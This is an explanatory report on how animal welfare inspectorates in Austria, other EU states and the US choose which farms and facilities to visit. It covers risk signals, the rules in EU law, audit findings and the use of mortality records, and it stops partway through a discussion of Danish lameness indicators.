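# Risk-based targeting of animal welfare inspections

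## Why do inspectorates choose which farms to visit?

Animal welfare inspectorates are public bodies whose officers check that people who keep animals obey welfare law. Few have the staff to visit more than a small share of the farms in their area each year, so they have to choose. They pick some farms at random and visit others because somebody has complained. They also pick farms when facts already on file, such as a high death rate, an earlier breach or missing paperwork, suggest that a visit is more likely to find a problem. This last practice is usually called risk-based selection, and EU law requires member states to use it.

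Obenaus, Kuchling and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk-based prioritization of official animal welfare inspections using machine learning* that the Austrian state of Styria had 19,549 farms with livestock in 2023 and 38 official veterinarians responsible for welfare inspections in 2021. An Austrian ordinance requires inspections of at least 2% of farms a year, or about 400 visits in Styria. At that rate, an inspectorate that visited every farm in turn would reach each one once in fifty years.

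Four hundred visits among 38 people is ten or eleven each, but the same people have many other duties. The *Veterinärbericht 2021*, the yearly veterinary report of the Styrian state government (Amt der Steiermärkischen Landesregierung), records 748 welfare checks on farms by official veterinarians that year, counting complaints and return visits. It also records 1,301 checks on people who keep pets, 556 on milk hygiene and 540 on the use of medicines, though a single trip can cover several of these subjects. When another duty takes longer than planned, inspectorates drop welfare visits. In 2022 Styria ran short of the freelance veterinarians who normally inspect animals and meat at slaughterhouses, so the state sent its own veterinarians instead, and some planned welfare visits never took place.

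That episode comes from *Landwirtschaftliche Nutztierhaltung* (2024), an audit of farm subsidies and welfare checks by the Rechnungshof, Austria's national audit office. The auditors used a wider count of about 26,000 Styrian animal keepers, taken from a national database, so their 2% is nearer 520 visits than 400. Styria made between 454 and 528 planned visits a year from 2018 to 2022. It met the quota in only three of those five years, and in two of the three only by adding visits from outside the risk-based selection. The state has since raised its target to 2.05% to allow for farms that turn out to have given up their animals.

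Even neighbours do not all have a quota of this kind. In Bavaria, the law rarely sets a share of farms to inspect or an interval between visits, according to a state government answer published by the Bavarian parliament, the Bayerischer Landtag.

### What an inspector looks for

In Austria the federal parliament makes animal welfare law and the states enforce it through official veterinarians who work for the district authorities. The ordinance also lets a state appoint other qualified people, such as zoologists, for some checks, but Styria had not done so at the time of the audit.

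Inspectors work from a checklist, and the problems they find are often mundane. The Finnish Food Authority's page *Animal welfare inspections based on sampling* gives examples such as incomplete records, too little material to keep the animals occupied, structural faults in the housing and too many animals for the space. An Austrian example is a damp floor with too little bedding. Any breach an inspector records counts as a non-compliance, so the term covers everything from a missing register entry to starving animals.

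Deciding whether a farm is compliant also involves a fair amount of judgement. *Cattle Cleanliness from the View of Swedish Farmers* (2021) reports that inspectors found at least one animal that was not clean enough on 49% of 371 cattle farms, but marked only 33% of the farms as non-compliant on cleanliness. Most of the farms with dirty animals had ten or fewer, and inspectors have to decide when a few dirty animals amount to a breach. *Assessment of Welfare Problems in Finnish Cattle and Pig Farms* (2019) found regional differences in how often inspectors recorded breaches, mostly under loosely worded requirements such as an adequate lying area or hoof care when necessary. Some of this variation may come from differences between inspectors rather than between farms. In Styria, veterinarians compare their assessments in training sessions to reduce this kind of variation.

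The consequences of a breach depend on how serious it is. If the keeper is hardly to blame and the animals have barely suffered, an Austrian inspector may point out the breach and take no further action. More often, the authority sets a deadline for fixing the problem, and an inspector may return to check. Keepers can also be fined, with a minimum of €2,000 for serious cruelty. In cases of cruelty, officers can remove animals immediately or have them painlessly killed. If the authority has punished someone for cruelty more than once, it can ban them from keeping animals. A farm that receives EU subsidies can also lose part of them under the EU's conditionality system, which was called cross-compliance until 2022.

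Officials vary a lot in how readily they use these powers. The Rechnungshof found that over five years the district of Weiz imposed 21 bans on keeping animals, while neighbouring Hartberg-Fürstenfeld, with slightly more keepers, imposed none.

### Measuring, finding and responding

An inspector's visit to a farm can serve quite different purposes, and it helps to keep them apart.

Inspectorates visit some farms at random to estimate the base rate, which is the share of all farms that are non-compliant. Every farm has the same chance of a random visit, so the share of these visits that find a non-compliance is an estimate of the base rate. Random visits are a poor way to catch any particular offender, but they give the inspectorate a base rate to compare its other results with.

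Inspectorates use risk-based selection to find breaches. They send officers to farms with risk signals, which are recorded facts that predict non-compliance before a visit. If the signals predict well, these visits find more breaches than random ones. For the same reason, they can't be used to estimate how common breaches are among all farms.

When a neighbour, a walker or the police report a particular keeper, the authority has to decide whether to carry out a suspicion-based inspection. In Austria, these reports can be anonymous. *Animal husbandry; implementation of animal welfare controls*, a guide from the Bavarian district authority Landratsamt Bad Tölz-Wolfratshausen, explains that authorities can inspect livestock farms without any suspicion, but private keepers only when there is some.

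Styria uses all three. From 2018 to 2022 it chose 80% of its sample by risk and 20% at random, and it also recorded between 139 and 203 suspicion-based inspections a year. Upper Austria, with a similar number of keepers, recorded between 16 and 35. The auditors found that district authorities in both states failed to enter some of these visits in the national database, so the gap probably reflects differences in record-keeping at least as much as differences between farms. In the Swedish cattle inspections, reports of suspected mistreatment prompted only 4% of visits. Another 19% were follow-ups, which check whether a keeper has fixed a known fault.

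Mixing up these purposes leads to bad statistics. In the Styrian inspection records for 2019 to 2023, Obenaus and colleagues found a non-compliance in 8.1% of cases, where a case is one farm in one year. This figure isn't a reliable estimate of how many Styrian farms break the rules, because officials had picked many of the farms for a reason, some of them for reasons to do with feed or milk. Nobody could reconstruct how likely each farm had been to get a visit, so nobody could correct for this selection. The true rate could be lower if officials were good at picking farms that break the rules, or higher if they had no cause to notice the worst farms.

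Peter Wagner, then Styria's veterinary director, gave a similar warning in the Amt der Steiermärkischen Landesregierung's report. The share of visits that find faults may rise because the authorities are choosing farms better, or because the rules have become too dense for farmers to follow, and not because the authorities are doing a worse job. The share may fall just because inspectors are badly trained.

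### How much targeting can gain

An invented region has 10,000 farms, of which 20%, or 2,000, are non-compliant. The inspectorate can make 200 visits a year, which is 2% of farms, as in Austria. For simplicity, inspectors in this example always spot the problem when they visit a non-compliant farm.

If the inspectorate picks its 200 farms at random, it should find about 40 cases, give or take five or six in a typical year. Its hit rate, the share of visits on which it finds non-compliance, is then 20%, the same as the base rate. If it instead uses risk signals to choose farms and finds non-compliance on 80 of the 200 visits, its hit rate rises to 40%. The lift, which is the hit rate of targeted visits divided by the hit rate of random visits, is then 2.

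Finding twice as many cases for the same money is a real gain. But coverage, the share of all non-compliant farms that the year's visits find, is only 4% (80 of 2,000), and the other 1,920 farms carry on as before.

| How the inspectorate picks 200 farms | Cases found | Hit rate | Lift | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By lot | 40 | 20% | 1 | 2% |
| By risk signals | 80 | 40% | 2 | 4% |
| With perfect foresight | 200 | 100% | 5 | 10% |

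The bottom row is the ceiling. Even an inspectorate that never wasted a visit would miss nine non-compliant farms in ten, because it has 200 visits and there are 2,000 farms to find. The general rule is short:

coverage = lift × (visits ÷ farms)

The base rate cancels out because it multiplies both the number of cases found and the number there are to find. It does limit how high the lift can go, since no hit rate can exceed 100%. If 20% of farms are non-compliant, the lift can't be more than 5. If only 5% are, it could in principle reach 20, though an inspectorate would need extraordinarily good signals to get close to that.

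An inspectorate can also use the rule to calculate how many visits it would need to find more of the non-compliant farms. In the example, with a lift of 2, finding half of them would mean visiting a quarter of all farms, or 2,500 a year instead of 200. In practice it would need more visits than that, because inspectors start with the farms that have the strongest signals, and those further down the list differ less from a random draw. The lift therefore falls as visits increase, and reaches 1 when inspectors visit every farm.

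An inspectorate can have a high hit rate and low coverage, so reporting only the hit rate leaves out most of the information needed to judge its targeting. It can't calculate lift without making some random visits, because the hit rate from those visits is the denominator.

### Likely to break the rules, or likely to do harm?

So far "risk" has meant the probability that an inspector would find a breach. In ordinary speech, and in most other kinds of risk assessment, it also takes in how bad the breach would be. For animals that depends on how severe the suffering is, how long it lasts and how many of them it affects. A crude way to combine all this is to multiply:

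expected harm = probability of a breach × severity × days × number of animals

Two invented farms show how much the choice matters. The first is a small cattle farm with an elderly owner, patchy paperwork and a 50% chance of a breach. The likely breach is damp bedding that affects 10 calves for 20 days, with a severity of 1. The second is a well-organised farm with 1,000 pigs and a 10% chance of a breach. A breach there would be an outbreak of tail biting that leaves 200 pigs with untreated wounds for 30 days, with a severity of 3.

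The cattle farm is five times as likely to have a breach, but the pig farm scores higher on expected harm, at 0.1 × 3 × 30 × 200 = 1,800 compared with 0.5 × 1 × 20 × 10 = 100. On these numbers, the chance of a breach on the pig farm would have to fall to about half a per cent before expected harm favoured visiting the cattle farm.

Ranking farms by expected harm alone has drawbacks. Severity scores are a matter of opinion, and comparing them between species is harder still. Large herds would nearly always rank above small ones, so a smallholder with three starving cows might never see an inspector unless somebody complained. Nine out of ten visits to farms like the pig farm would find nothing, so an inspectorate judged by the share of its visits that find a problem would appear to be wasting its time. It could raise that share by visiting farms with untidy records, but this would do very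 little for the animals.

How long a breach lasts depends partly on how often the inspectorate visits. Where planned visits come once in fifty years on average, a breach that nobody outside the farm can see may continue until the farmer notices it or stops farming. This is a reason to give some extra weight to closed buildings, where passers-by can't see a breach and report it.

In practice the two meanings tend to blur. One of Styria's selection criteria rates a farm as higher risk if it has more animals than average and keeps no more than two species. This may be because large specialised farms are more likely to break the rules, or because more animals suffer when they do, but the Rechnungshof does not give the reason in its summary of the criteria. The ranking model that Obenaus and colleagues built for Styria is clearer. It predicts whether an inspection will end in a recorded deficiency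 or a criminal complaint, regardless of severity, so it gives a wet floor the same weight as a dying herd.

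## What does the law tell inspectorates to consider?

EU law uses the wider meaning of risk, which includes how bad a breach would be. *Regulation (EU) 2017/625 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) defines risk as "a function of the probability of an adverse effect" and of its severity, and the adverse effects it covers include those on animal welfare. The definition does not specify how to combine probability and severity, so multiplying them is one of many permitted formulas. It also leaves out how long the harm lasts and how many animals it affects. A model that predicts only the chance of a breach, like the one for Styria, covers the probability in this definition but not the severity.

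The regulation governs official controls, which are checks by public authorities on businesses in the food and farming chain. It replaced Regulation 882/2004 in December 2019. It covers animal welfare, food safety, feed, animal disease, pesticides and organic labels, so the rule that welfare inspectors follow must also suit checks for problems such as mislabelled olive oil.

### The factors in Article 9

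Article 9, as the European Union adopted it in 2017, covers whom authorities must inspect and how often. They must check all operators "regularly, on a risk basis and with appropriate frequency", taking account of five things. Four of these matter for welfare, while the other, signs that a business may be misleading consumers about its food, has little to do with how animals live.

Identified risks can come from the animals, what the operator does with them and where, and products or processes that may affect welfare. On a pig farm, that could mean the number of pigs, the type of housing or a remote location. An inspectorate can know all this without having visited the farm. But these facts describe a kind of farm, so two farms with the same sheds and the same number of pigs look equally risky even if only one of the farmers is careful.

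Inspectorates can learn more about a particular farmer from the operator's past record, which includes the results of earlier official controls and compliance with any of the rules that the regulation covers. A dairy farmer with a history of dirty milking equipment therefore has a relevant record even if nobody has ever checked the cows' bedding. But most farms have no welfare record at all. If planned visits reach 2% of farms a year, five years of visits cover at most 10%.

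Authorities must also consider the reliability and results of checks that operators do themselves or pay someone else to do. Where appropriate, this includes private quality assurance schemes, in which an industry body or a retailer sends its own auditors to member farms. Because authorities must consider how reliable a scheme's checks are, they cannot rely on a farm's membership alone.

The last factor is any information that might indicate non-compliance, which covers almost everything else. A neighbour's complaint, a slaughterhouse veterinarian's note about injuries, a sudden rise in deaths or a missing form could all count. Article 9 does not mention deaths, but a separate EU directive sets a mortality limit for farms that keep meat chickens at the highest densities.

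The rest of the article deals mostly with how authorities carry out the checks. Authorities must plan some checks to find deliberate breaches that operators hide by fraud or deception. They must arrive without notice unless notice is necessary and they can justify it, and they must disrupt businesses as little as they can without making the checks less effective.

Much of this was already in Article 3 of Regulation 882/2004, which required regular, risk-based controls. It listed identified risks, operators' past records, the reliability of their own checks and any information suggesting a breach as factors to consider. The 2017 text added location and the results of operators' own checks, and explicitly mentioned private assurance schemes. It also added a duty to look for fraud, an instruction to limit disruption and the phrase "all operators". That phrase makes it harder to defend leaving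 out whole groups of farms.

### What Article 9 leaves open

Article 9 sets no weights, scoring method or minimum number of visits, and it does not require a random sample. A country without a national quota like Austria's has to decide for itself what "regularly" means.

The lack of weights matters because the choice of weights can change which farm ranks highest. In an invented example, three farms are each scored from 0 to 3 on the four factors, where 3 is the most worrying. A large pig farm with a clean record and good private audits gets 3 for identified risks and 0 for everything else. A cattle farm with a recent breach gets 1 for identified risks, 3 for past record and 1 for its own checks. A small sheep farm gets 2 for its own checks because nobody audits it, and 3 on the remaining factor because a neighbour has complained.

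| Weights | Pig farm | Cattle farm | Sheep farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Identified risks count triple | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Past record counts triple | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| Other information counts triple | 3 | 5 | 11 |

Each farm ranks first under one of these schemes, and an inspectorate could defend any of the schemes under Article 9. Two neighbouring districts could therefore visit quite different farms while both obeying the law. This flexibility is sensible up to a point, since the same article has to work for Finnish dairy farms and Spanish pig units. But an outsider who hears only that an inspectorate uses risk-based selection learns very little about how it chooses farms.

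### Subsidy checks

EU law is more exact about how many farms to inspect when subsidies are involved. The conditions for most of these payments include EU welfare rules for calves, pigs and farm animals in general, and governments have to check a share of the claimants.

Until 2022, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 809/2014* (2014) set the detailed rules. Each control authority had to visit at least 1% of the claimants it was responsible for. It had to choose between 20% and 25% of that minimum at random, to make the sample more representative, and the rest by risk analysis. For a country with 50,000 claimants, the minimum was 500 visits, with 100 to 125 chosen at random. Follow-up visits to farms with known faults were exempt from this selection.

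Authorities could analyse risk farm by farm, or by type of farm or area. They could take into account whether a farmer used the official advisory service or belonged to a relevant certification scheme. They could also leave scheme members out of the risk-based sample, but still had to apply risk factors to any rules that the scheme did not cover. If inspections often found breaches of rules that the scheme did cover, the authority had to reassess the risk factors for those rules. Authorities could not exempt scheme members from the random sample, so it was one of the few ways to check whether the trust in a scheme was justified.

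The same regulation required authorities to review the risk analysis every year, but only in its chapter on whether farmers qualified for payments. They had to work out how relevant each risk factor was and compare the results of the risk-based sample with those of the random one, which is more or less a calculation of lift. The chapter on cross-compliance, which included welfare, had no equally explicit yearly duty, but it did require more checks the following year if inspectors found a significant degree of non-compliance with a rule.

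Conditionality replaced cross-compliance in January 2023. The rules in force since 1 January 2026 (European Union, 2026) keep the 1% minimum and require a new risk analysis every year. The sample must include "a random component", but the rules do not set a percentage for it. On a literal reading, a government could comply by choosing a single farm at random. Governments can also count checks made under other control systems, provided these are at least as effective as a conditionality visit.

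Farms that claim for no more than 10 hectares of eligible land are exempt from conditionality checks and penalties. The EU first exempted small farms in 2024 and rewrote the exemption in a reform of December 2025. A limit in hectares makes some sense for rules about soil and water but is odd for welfare, because a shed with several thousand pigs can stand on less than one hectare. Such a farm must still obey welfare law and is still subject to Article 9, but the EU sets no minimum number of visits for it.

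Many livestock farms were already outside the system because they claimed no relevant subsidy. The European Court of Auditors' *Animal welfare in the EU* (2018) estimates that the general welfare conditions applied to about 55% of EU farms with livestock, and the pig rules to about 65% of pig farms. The figure for pig farms was 7% in Slovakia and nearly 100% in Belgium, Germany and Luxembourg. Most poultry farms were also outside the system.

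For farms inside the system, the usual penalty is 3% of the year's payments, or €600 for a farmer who receives €20,000. If the same breach persists or recurs within three years, the penalty normally rises to 10%, or €2,000. It is at least 15% for a deliberate breach, and there is no penalty if the consequences are insignificant. Inspectors' records are therefore used to set penalties as well as to choose which farms to visit next.

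### Finland, Ireland and the Czech Republic

Finland now allows a larger random share than the old rules did. *Ehdollisuuden valvonta tuotantoeläintiloilla* (Mustajärvi, 2026), a state veterinarian's talk at a training event on livestock subsidies, gives the split as 20–40% random and 60–80% risk-based. Together, these checks must reach at least 1% of farms that claim certain EU subsidies. They cover cattle, pigs, sheep, goats, meat chickens, turkeys and farms with more than 350 laying hens, but an inspector checking conditionality looks at every species of farm animal on the site.

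Finnish inspectors have found faults on about a third of these farms in recent years, but that figure includes both random and targeted visits. Some faults don't reduce the farmer's subsidy, because Finnish welfare law is stricter than the EU rules tied to the payments. If an inspector finds a breach of the subsidy conditions during another kind of check, the Finnish Food Authority can extend that check into a conditionality case. The authority took over this work from regional agencies on 1 January 2026, partly to make inspections more uniform across the country.

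Ireland has kept the old range. Cunnane reports in *Up to 25% of conditionality inspections to be randomly inspected* that it picks 20–25% of its conditionality inspections at random and the rest by risk analysis. Tips from other public bodies, such as local authorities and the national parks service, can also lead to an inspection.

The Czech State Veterinary Administration does its risk analysis centrally and aims to check 1% of subsidy claimants a year. Its criteria, as Švestková, Pištěková and colleagues (2024), in *Deficiencies in livestock holdings with respect to animal welfare*, describe them, include:

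- the number and species of animals
- faults at welfare visits in earlier years
- the results of checks at slaughterhouses
- the number of animals that go to rendering plants and slaughterhouses

The criteria that Švestková and colleagues name fit Article 9 fairly well. Herd size and species count as identified risks, earlier faults as the past record, and the slaughterhouse and rendering figures as information that might indicate non-compliance. Private assurance is not among the criteria, although the list is not complete.

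The list is more concrete than Article 9, but an outsider could not use it to reproduce the selection. A farm with 1,000 cattle will usually send more carcasses to the rendering plant than a farm with 50, even if it looks after its animals better. The raw count therefore partly measures farm size unless the administration divides it by the number of animals. Švestková and colleagues do not explain whether it does this, or how much each criterion counts.

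They analysed 2,031 checks from 2016 to 2020, of which 14.5% found at least one fault. They did not report separate results for farms that the administration had picked by risk, so the figure can't show whether the risk criteria work. Farmers most often broke the requirements on materials and sharp edges in animal housing, on feed and drinking water, and on the keeper's inspection of livestock. A lack of water could raise the number of deaths in rendering records, but a sharp edge on a pen rarely will.

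### How governments applied the rules

For its 2018 report, the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending and policy, visited France, Poland, Romania, the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia and the Italian region of Sardinia. Regulation 882/2004, which was still in force, had required risk-based inspections for more than a decade.

The written rules were mostly good. In France, inspectors had to plan farm visits using the operator's history, complaints, preventive treatments, slaughterhouse data, death rates and indicators such as milk quality or the interval between calvings. But North Rhine-Westphalia, Poland and Romania could not show the auditors how they had used their risk factors to pick farms. They may have used the factors but kept poor records, or local officials may have picked farms they already knew or could easily reach. All five governments mostly left the risk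 analysis to local authorities, and none had a system for checking whether it was done, or done well.

Italy exempted pig farms with fewer than 40 pigs or 6 sows from inspection, as well as farms with fewer than 50 sheep, goats or adult cattle. In Sardinia, the exemption covered 85% of pig farms, 67% of goat farms and 86% of farms with adult cattle. Romania had no formal exemption, but its inspectors did not visit "non-professional" farms, which kept 45% of the country's pigs and almost all its sheep and goats.

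The Commission replied that EU welfare law is aimed mainly at large intensive farms, so it is reasonable to inspect those first, but that governments must justify this in their risk analysis and may not turn it into an exemption. This argument seems right for Sardinia, where the excluded farms may have kept a modest share of the animals, but it is a weak defence of the Romanian practice, which left out nearly every sheep in the country. Excluded farms are also likely to stay excluded, because they can't acquire a bad record without being inspected.

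Targeting was weaker still for animals in transport. Of the five governments, only France had identified risk areas for roadside checks, and the auditors found no evidence that inspectors used them. The EU's TRACES system records cross-border journeys online, but inspectors seldom used it to choose which lorries to stop. One reason was that local authorities could see only journeys that began, ended, stopped at an official resting point or crossed the EU's border in their area, so they could not look up lorries that were just passing through. The Commission pointed to better practice in Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

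The auditors also criticised authorities for handling complaints one by one. None of the five had a central register that could show where problems were building up. The Commission answered that no law requires such a register, that complaints can be biased and that people outside a farm never see many breaches. These are good reasons not to rely on complaints alone, but they don't explain why an authority wouldn't want to count them.

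Past records were also a problem because they depended on what inspectors chose to write down and pass on. In Romania, a farm could fail up to 30% of the relevant points in a subsidy check and still count as fully compliant. The country checked about 13,500 farms in 2016, far above the 1% minimum, and penalised three of them. The Commission objected that a low number of penalties doesn't by itself prove that a system is too lenient. Even so, records that show almost every farm as compliant don't help the next risk analysis identify which farms are riskier. Poland had no formal arrangement for reporting breaches found in official welfare inspections to the agency that cut subsidies. Romania had one, but officials had not used it by the time of the audit.

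### Laboratories

Checks on animal experiments come under Directive 2010/63/EU, not Article 9. Article 34 of that directive requires authorities to base the frequency of inspections on a risk analysis of each establishment. They must consider the number and species of animals, the establishment's compliance record, the number and types of projects, and any information that might indicate non-compliance.

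The directive's list is close to the one for farms, with two differences. It includes the type of project, which reflects severity at least indirectly, since an experiment involving repeated surgery can cause far more suffering than one involving a change of diet. It also leaves out private accreditation, such as a laboratory's membership of a voluntary scheme.

The minimum frequencies are also much higher. Each year, authorities must inspect at least a third of the establishments that use animals, so a laboratory can expect an inspector about every three years on average, compared with every fifty for a farm in Styria. Authorities choose the third by risk, so they may return to the same laboratories while others wait longer. They must visit breeders, suppliers and users of monkeys and other primates at least once a year, and an appropriate share of all visits must be unannounced.

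### Inspection dates in the United States

European inspectorates mostly draw up a yearly list of farms to inspect, while the US Department of Agriculture gives each facility a date by which its next inspection is due. The department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) enforces the Animal Welfare Act, which covers dog breeders, zoos, laboratories and animal transporters but not ordinary livestock farms.

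APHIS calls its method the Risk-Based Inspection System. An algorithm in the agency's database sets a minimum inspection frequency for each facility from several criteria, including past compliance, so a breeder with a bad record should be inspected more often. Under APHIS's *Animal Care Inspection Guide* (2025), inspectors must meet the database's deadline for facilities in the top grade, High Inspection Frequency, and for those with a "direct" non-compliance, which is a breach that is having a serious or severe effect on an animal at the time of the inspection. An inspector who can't meet one of these deadlines must tell a supervisor beforehand so that somebody else can go.

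Under the rule on direct breaches, the severity of a breach affects how soon inspectors return. A kennel could get an early return visit because one dog has an untreated eye infection, but not because its paperwork has several faults. Scheduling inspections by due date does not by itself produce the random sample that APHIS would need to calculate lift.

APHIS must inspect research facilities at least once every fiscal year, whatever their record. Such a minimum can waste visits. In an earlier audit, USDA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found that APHIS inspected an average of 1,117 research facilities a year. The office recommended that the agency consider more limited inspections of facilities that had not used, handled or transported any animals.

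APHIS may also have cut back inspections of some laboratories because they held private accreditation, which is a more controversial ground. The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Challenging the USDA’s Secret Policy on Laboratory Inspections* describes internal records showing that inspectors only partially inspected laboratories accredited by AAALAC International, a private body. The fund is an advocacy group and a party to the dispute. By its account, the department had earlier said publicly that it would not inspect less often because of private certification. EU farm inspectors may openly take private checks into account if they also consider how reliable those checks are.

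The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Animal Care Program Oversight of Dog Breeder Inspections* (2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how the system works in practice. APHIS did not follow its own inspection schedule for 95% of the breeders in the sample, and 29% of the inspections were late. Three breeders had waited more than a year past the due date. Inspectors blamed a staff shortage, but the algorithm also got some of the dates wrong. Because the dates in the database were unreliable, inspectors had to work them out by hand.

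The auditors also went along on inspections, and in 57% of the routine ones the inspector skipped at least one required element, such as checking medicines, food storage or all the enclosures. At one site, two inspectors didn't notice that the dogs had no water. Both agreed that it was a breach when the auditors pointed it out, but only one put it in the final report. At another site, a dog had died in a fight with a cage mate and the breeder received no citation. Because the algorithm uses past compliance to schedule visits, an unrecorded breach can't bring the next visit forward.

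APHIS also missed its time limit for 69% of the complaints about breeders in the sample. The limit was 30 days until April 2023 and 45 days after that. Officials told the auditors that they gave complaints lower priority than other work when assigning staff. The database could not produce a list of open complaints about dog breeders.

APHIS agreed with the findings and hired a contractor to help find and fix the errors in the due dates. It also promised regular reviews of the risk-based system, new criteria for how often to inspect and better training, with a target date of 30 November 2025. The agency had only 115 inspectors and supervisors in March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Enforcement of the Animal Welfare Act* (2025), which warns that efforts to cut the department's staff may weaken its oversight further.

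According to the American Kennel Club's *Current AWA Licensing and Inspections* (2026), APHIS made 5,255 routine inspections in 2025 and about 328 focused ones, which follow up a complaint or a known breach. The agency had more than 16,000 licensees and registrants in 2023. If that number has not changed much, it made roughly one routine visit for every three of them in 2025. It judged about 97% of the sites on routine visits to be substantially compliant, but the Inspector General's auditors saw at least one breach at 80% of the breeders they visited.

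Both figures can be true. The auditors wanted to know whether breeders had corrected earlier breaches, so they visited places with a history of breaches, and they counted any breach they found. The 97% covers every kind of facility, and "substantially compliant" allows minor faults. But some of the gap may also come from inspectors overlooking breaches when no auditor is with them.

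## Do deaths and disease records reveal poor welfare?

Inspectors can overlook a breach or leave it out of the report, and most farms go years without a visit. But when an animal dies or falls ill, somebody usually has to record it, even on a farm that no welfare inspector has visited. If these records reflect how the animals live, they give an inspectorate a cheap risk signal for almost every farm. Studies comparing the records with farm visits suggest that they are a fairly good guide to some problems, such as lameness, but a very poor guide to others, such as fear of people.

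### From a dead cow to a death rate

Most of the research is on dairy cattle, because the data on them are best. Lutz, Zwygart and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Based Variables Used as Indicators of Dairy Cow Welfare at Farm Level*, note that EU law requires a record of every bovine animal's birth, movements and death. Kelly, More and colleagues (2011), in *Identification of key performance indicators for on-farm animal welfare incidents*, report that the Irish register also records how each animal left its herd: to a slaughterhouse, to an export centre, to a knackery (a plant that takes carcasses unfit for people to eat), through burial by the farmer, or to an unknown destination.

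In Styria the authority also gets figures from rendering plants, which collect fallen stock (animals that die or are killed on the farm other than for food). The plants record piglets separately from older pigs, and sort cattle into stillbirths and abortions, calves under six months, young stock up to two years, and adults. For sheep and goats the data are often too sparse to use. In *Development of a data-driven method for assessing health and welfare*, Thomann, Würbel and colleagues (2023) set out to cover all the common Swiss farm species, but decided that a method based on records was not yet feasible for sheep and goats.

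Age groups matter because deaths at different ages point to different problems, which a single figure for all cattle hides. A farm that loses newborn calves may be handling births badly, while one that loses adult cows may have many lame animals. Definitions of stillbirth also vary. Some studies count a calf that dies within 48 hours of birth as stillborn, and others don't give a limit. Irish farmers have 27 days to register a calf, and one that dies before then may never appear in the cattle register.

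To turn a count of deaths into a rate, the authority has to divide it by the number of animals that could have died. Lutz, Zwygart and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between common data-based indicators and the welfare of Swiss dairy*, herds, used a simple version:

cow mortality = dead and euthanised cows in a year ÷ cows in the herd × 100

Death rates are harder to calculate when animals come and go. A hypothetical pig farm has room for 500 animals, fattens three batches a year (1,500 pigs) and loses 30 of them. That is 6% of its places but 2% of its pigs. Thomann and colleagues' Swiss project set an alarm value of 3% for pig deaths, which this farm would exceed only if deaths were divided by places rather than pigs.

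Kelly and colleagues divided knackery disposals by the total number of cattle leaving the herd. This rate has a different weakness, which is that it also depends on how many cattle the farmer sells. A farmer who sends 5 cattle to the knackery and sells 45 has a rate of 10%. If prices fall the next year and she sells only 20, the rate rises to 20% even though she again sends 5 to the knackery.

A small herd's death rate is an unreliable sign of poor welfare, whichever denominator is used. Two deaths in a herd of 20 cows and 20 deaths in a herd of 200 both make 10%. Suppose that every cow has a 5% chance of dying in a given year, and that one death doesn't affect the chance of another. About 260 of every 1,000 small herds with ordinary care would then reach 10% each year by chance, compared with two or three of every 1,000 large herds. Actual death rates vary even more, because one infection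 can kill several animals.

Adding up deaths over several years makes it easier to distinguish a real problem from chance. Six deaths over three years in the herd of 20 would happen by chance only about 8% of the time, but the inspectorate would have to wait three years for the data. If it requires near-certainty before flagging a herd, it will almost never flag a small one.

These are normal herd sizes in much of Europe. Austrian cattle farms have 36 cattle on average, according to Obenaus and colleagues' Styrian study. The Swiss herds averaged 47 cows, and at least a quarter of the herds had no cow deaths in the year before the visit. In a herd of average size, a single death would have moved the death rate from the bottom of the range most of the way to the median. *Herd-level risk factors for cow and calf on-farm mortality* found that death rates varied widely between Estonian dairy herds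 and suggested using these rates to find problem herds. That seems reasonable for large farms, but on small ones much of the variation is due to chance.

### The mortality limit for meat chickens

For meat chickens, the EU has written a death rate into law. Directive 2007/43/EC normally allows a farmer to keep up to 33 kg of live birds per square metre. The limit rises to 39 kg for farms that meet extra requirements on ventilation and documentation, and to 42 kg for those that also have a good record. For this last step, official checks in the past two years must have found no breaches of the directive, and the farmer must follow a guide to good management. At least seven consecutive flocks from the same house must also have had a death rate below this limit:

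limit = 1% + 0.06% × age at slaughter in days

The limit is 3.4% (1% + 2.4%) for a flock slaughtered at 40 days and 3.1% for one slaughtered at 35 days. It rises with age because older birds have had more days on which to die.

The farmer divides each day's deaths by the number of birds in the house that day, then adds up the daily figures to get the rate. In a house that starts with 20,000 chickens, about 670 deaths over 40 days would reach the limit. A farm needs seven good flocks to qualify, which takes about a year.

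Farmers who keep more than 33 kg of birds per square metre must send the daily and cumulative death rates to the slaughterhouse with the birds. An official veterinarian there checks whether the figures are plausible, given how many birds arrive and how many of those are already dead. The veterinarian also looks for other signs of poor conditions, such as unusual levels of skin inflammation, parasites or general illness. If the death rate or the findings suggest poor welfare, the veterinarian must inform the farmer and the authority, who must both take appropriate action.

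This system is better than most, because the death figures arrive within weeks and somebody other than the farmer checks them. Its main weakness is that culled birds count as deaths, which gives a farmer close to the limit a reason to leave a lame chicken alive until slaughter. Leaving culls out of the count would be worse, since farmers could then keep their figures low by killing sick birds before they died. The penalty is also mild. Exceeding the limit is not illegal, but the farm may lose the right to stock the last 3 kg per square metre, and the authority can accept an explanation if the cause was exceptional or outside the farmer's control.

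### Checking the records against the animals

Researchers test a signal by visiting farms, assessing the animals directly and comparing the results with what the records would have predicted. They usually report sensitivity, which is the share of problem herds that the signal flags, and specificity, which is the share of other herds that it does not flag. A false alarm is a flagged herd that does not have a problem.

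*Evaluation of the performance of register data as indicators for dairy herds* (Otten, Toft and colleagues, 2019) tested whether four kinds of record could identify herds with many lame cows. Gait scores from 40 Danish herds showed that in ten of them at least 16% of the cows were clearly lame. The records covered cow deaths, cell counts in the milk (a sign of udder infection), the share of cows that were thin at slaughter, and variation in age at first calving. Cow deaths were the best indicator, and adding the other three made no significant difference. This is plausible, since leg and foot disorders are the main reason for 40% of euthanasia among Danish dairy cows.

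How well cow deaths worked depended almost entirely on the cut-off. With the national average of 5.7%, the death rate flagged 14 herds, including four of the ten with high lameness. Picking 14 herds out of a hat would have found three or four. When the researchers lowered the cut-off to 3.6%, which suited these herds best, it flagged all ten, but also 16 others. (The paper gives a specificity of 67% for this cut-off, but only 39% of the flagged herds had high lameness, which implies a specificity of about 47%.)

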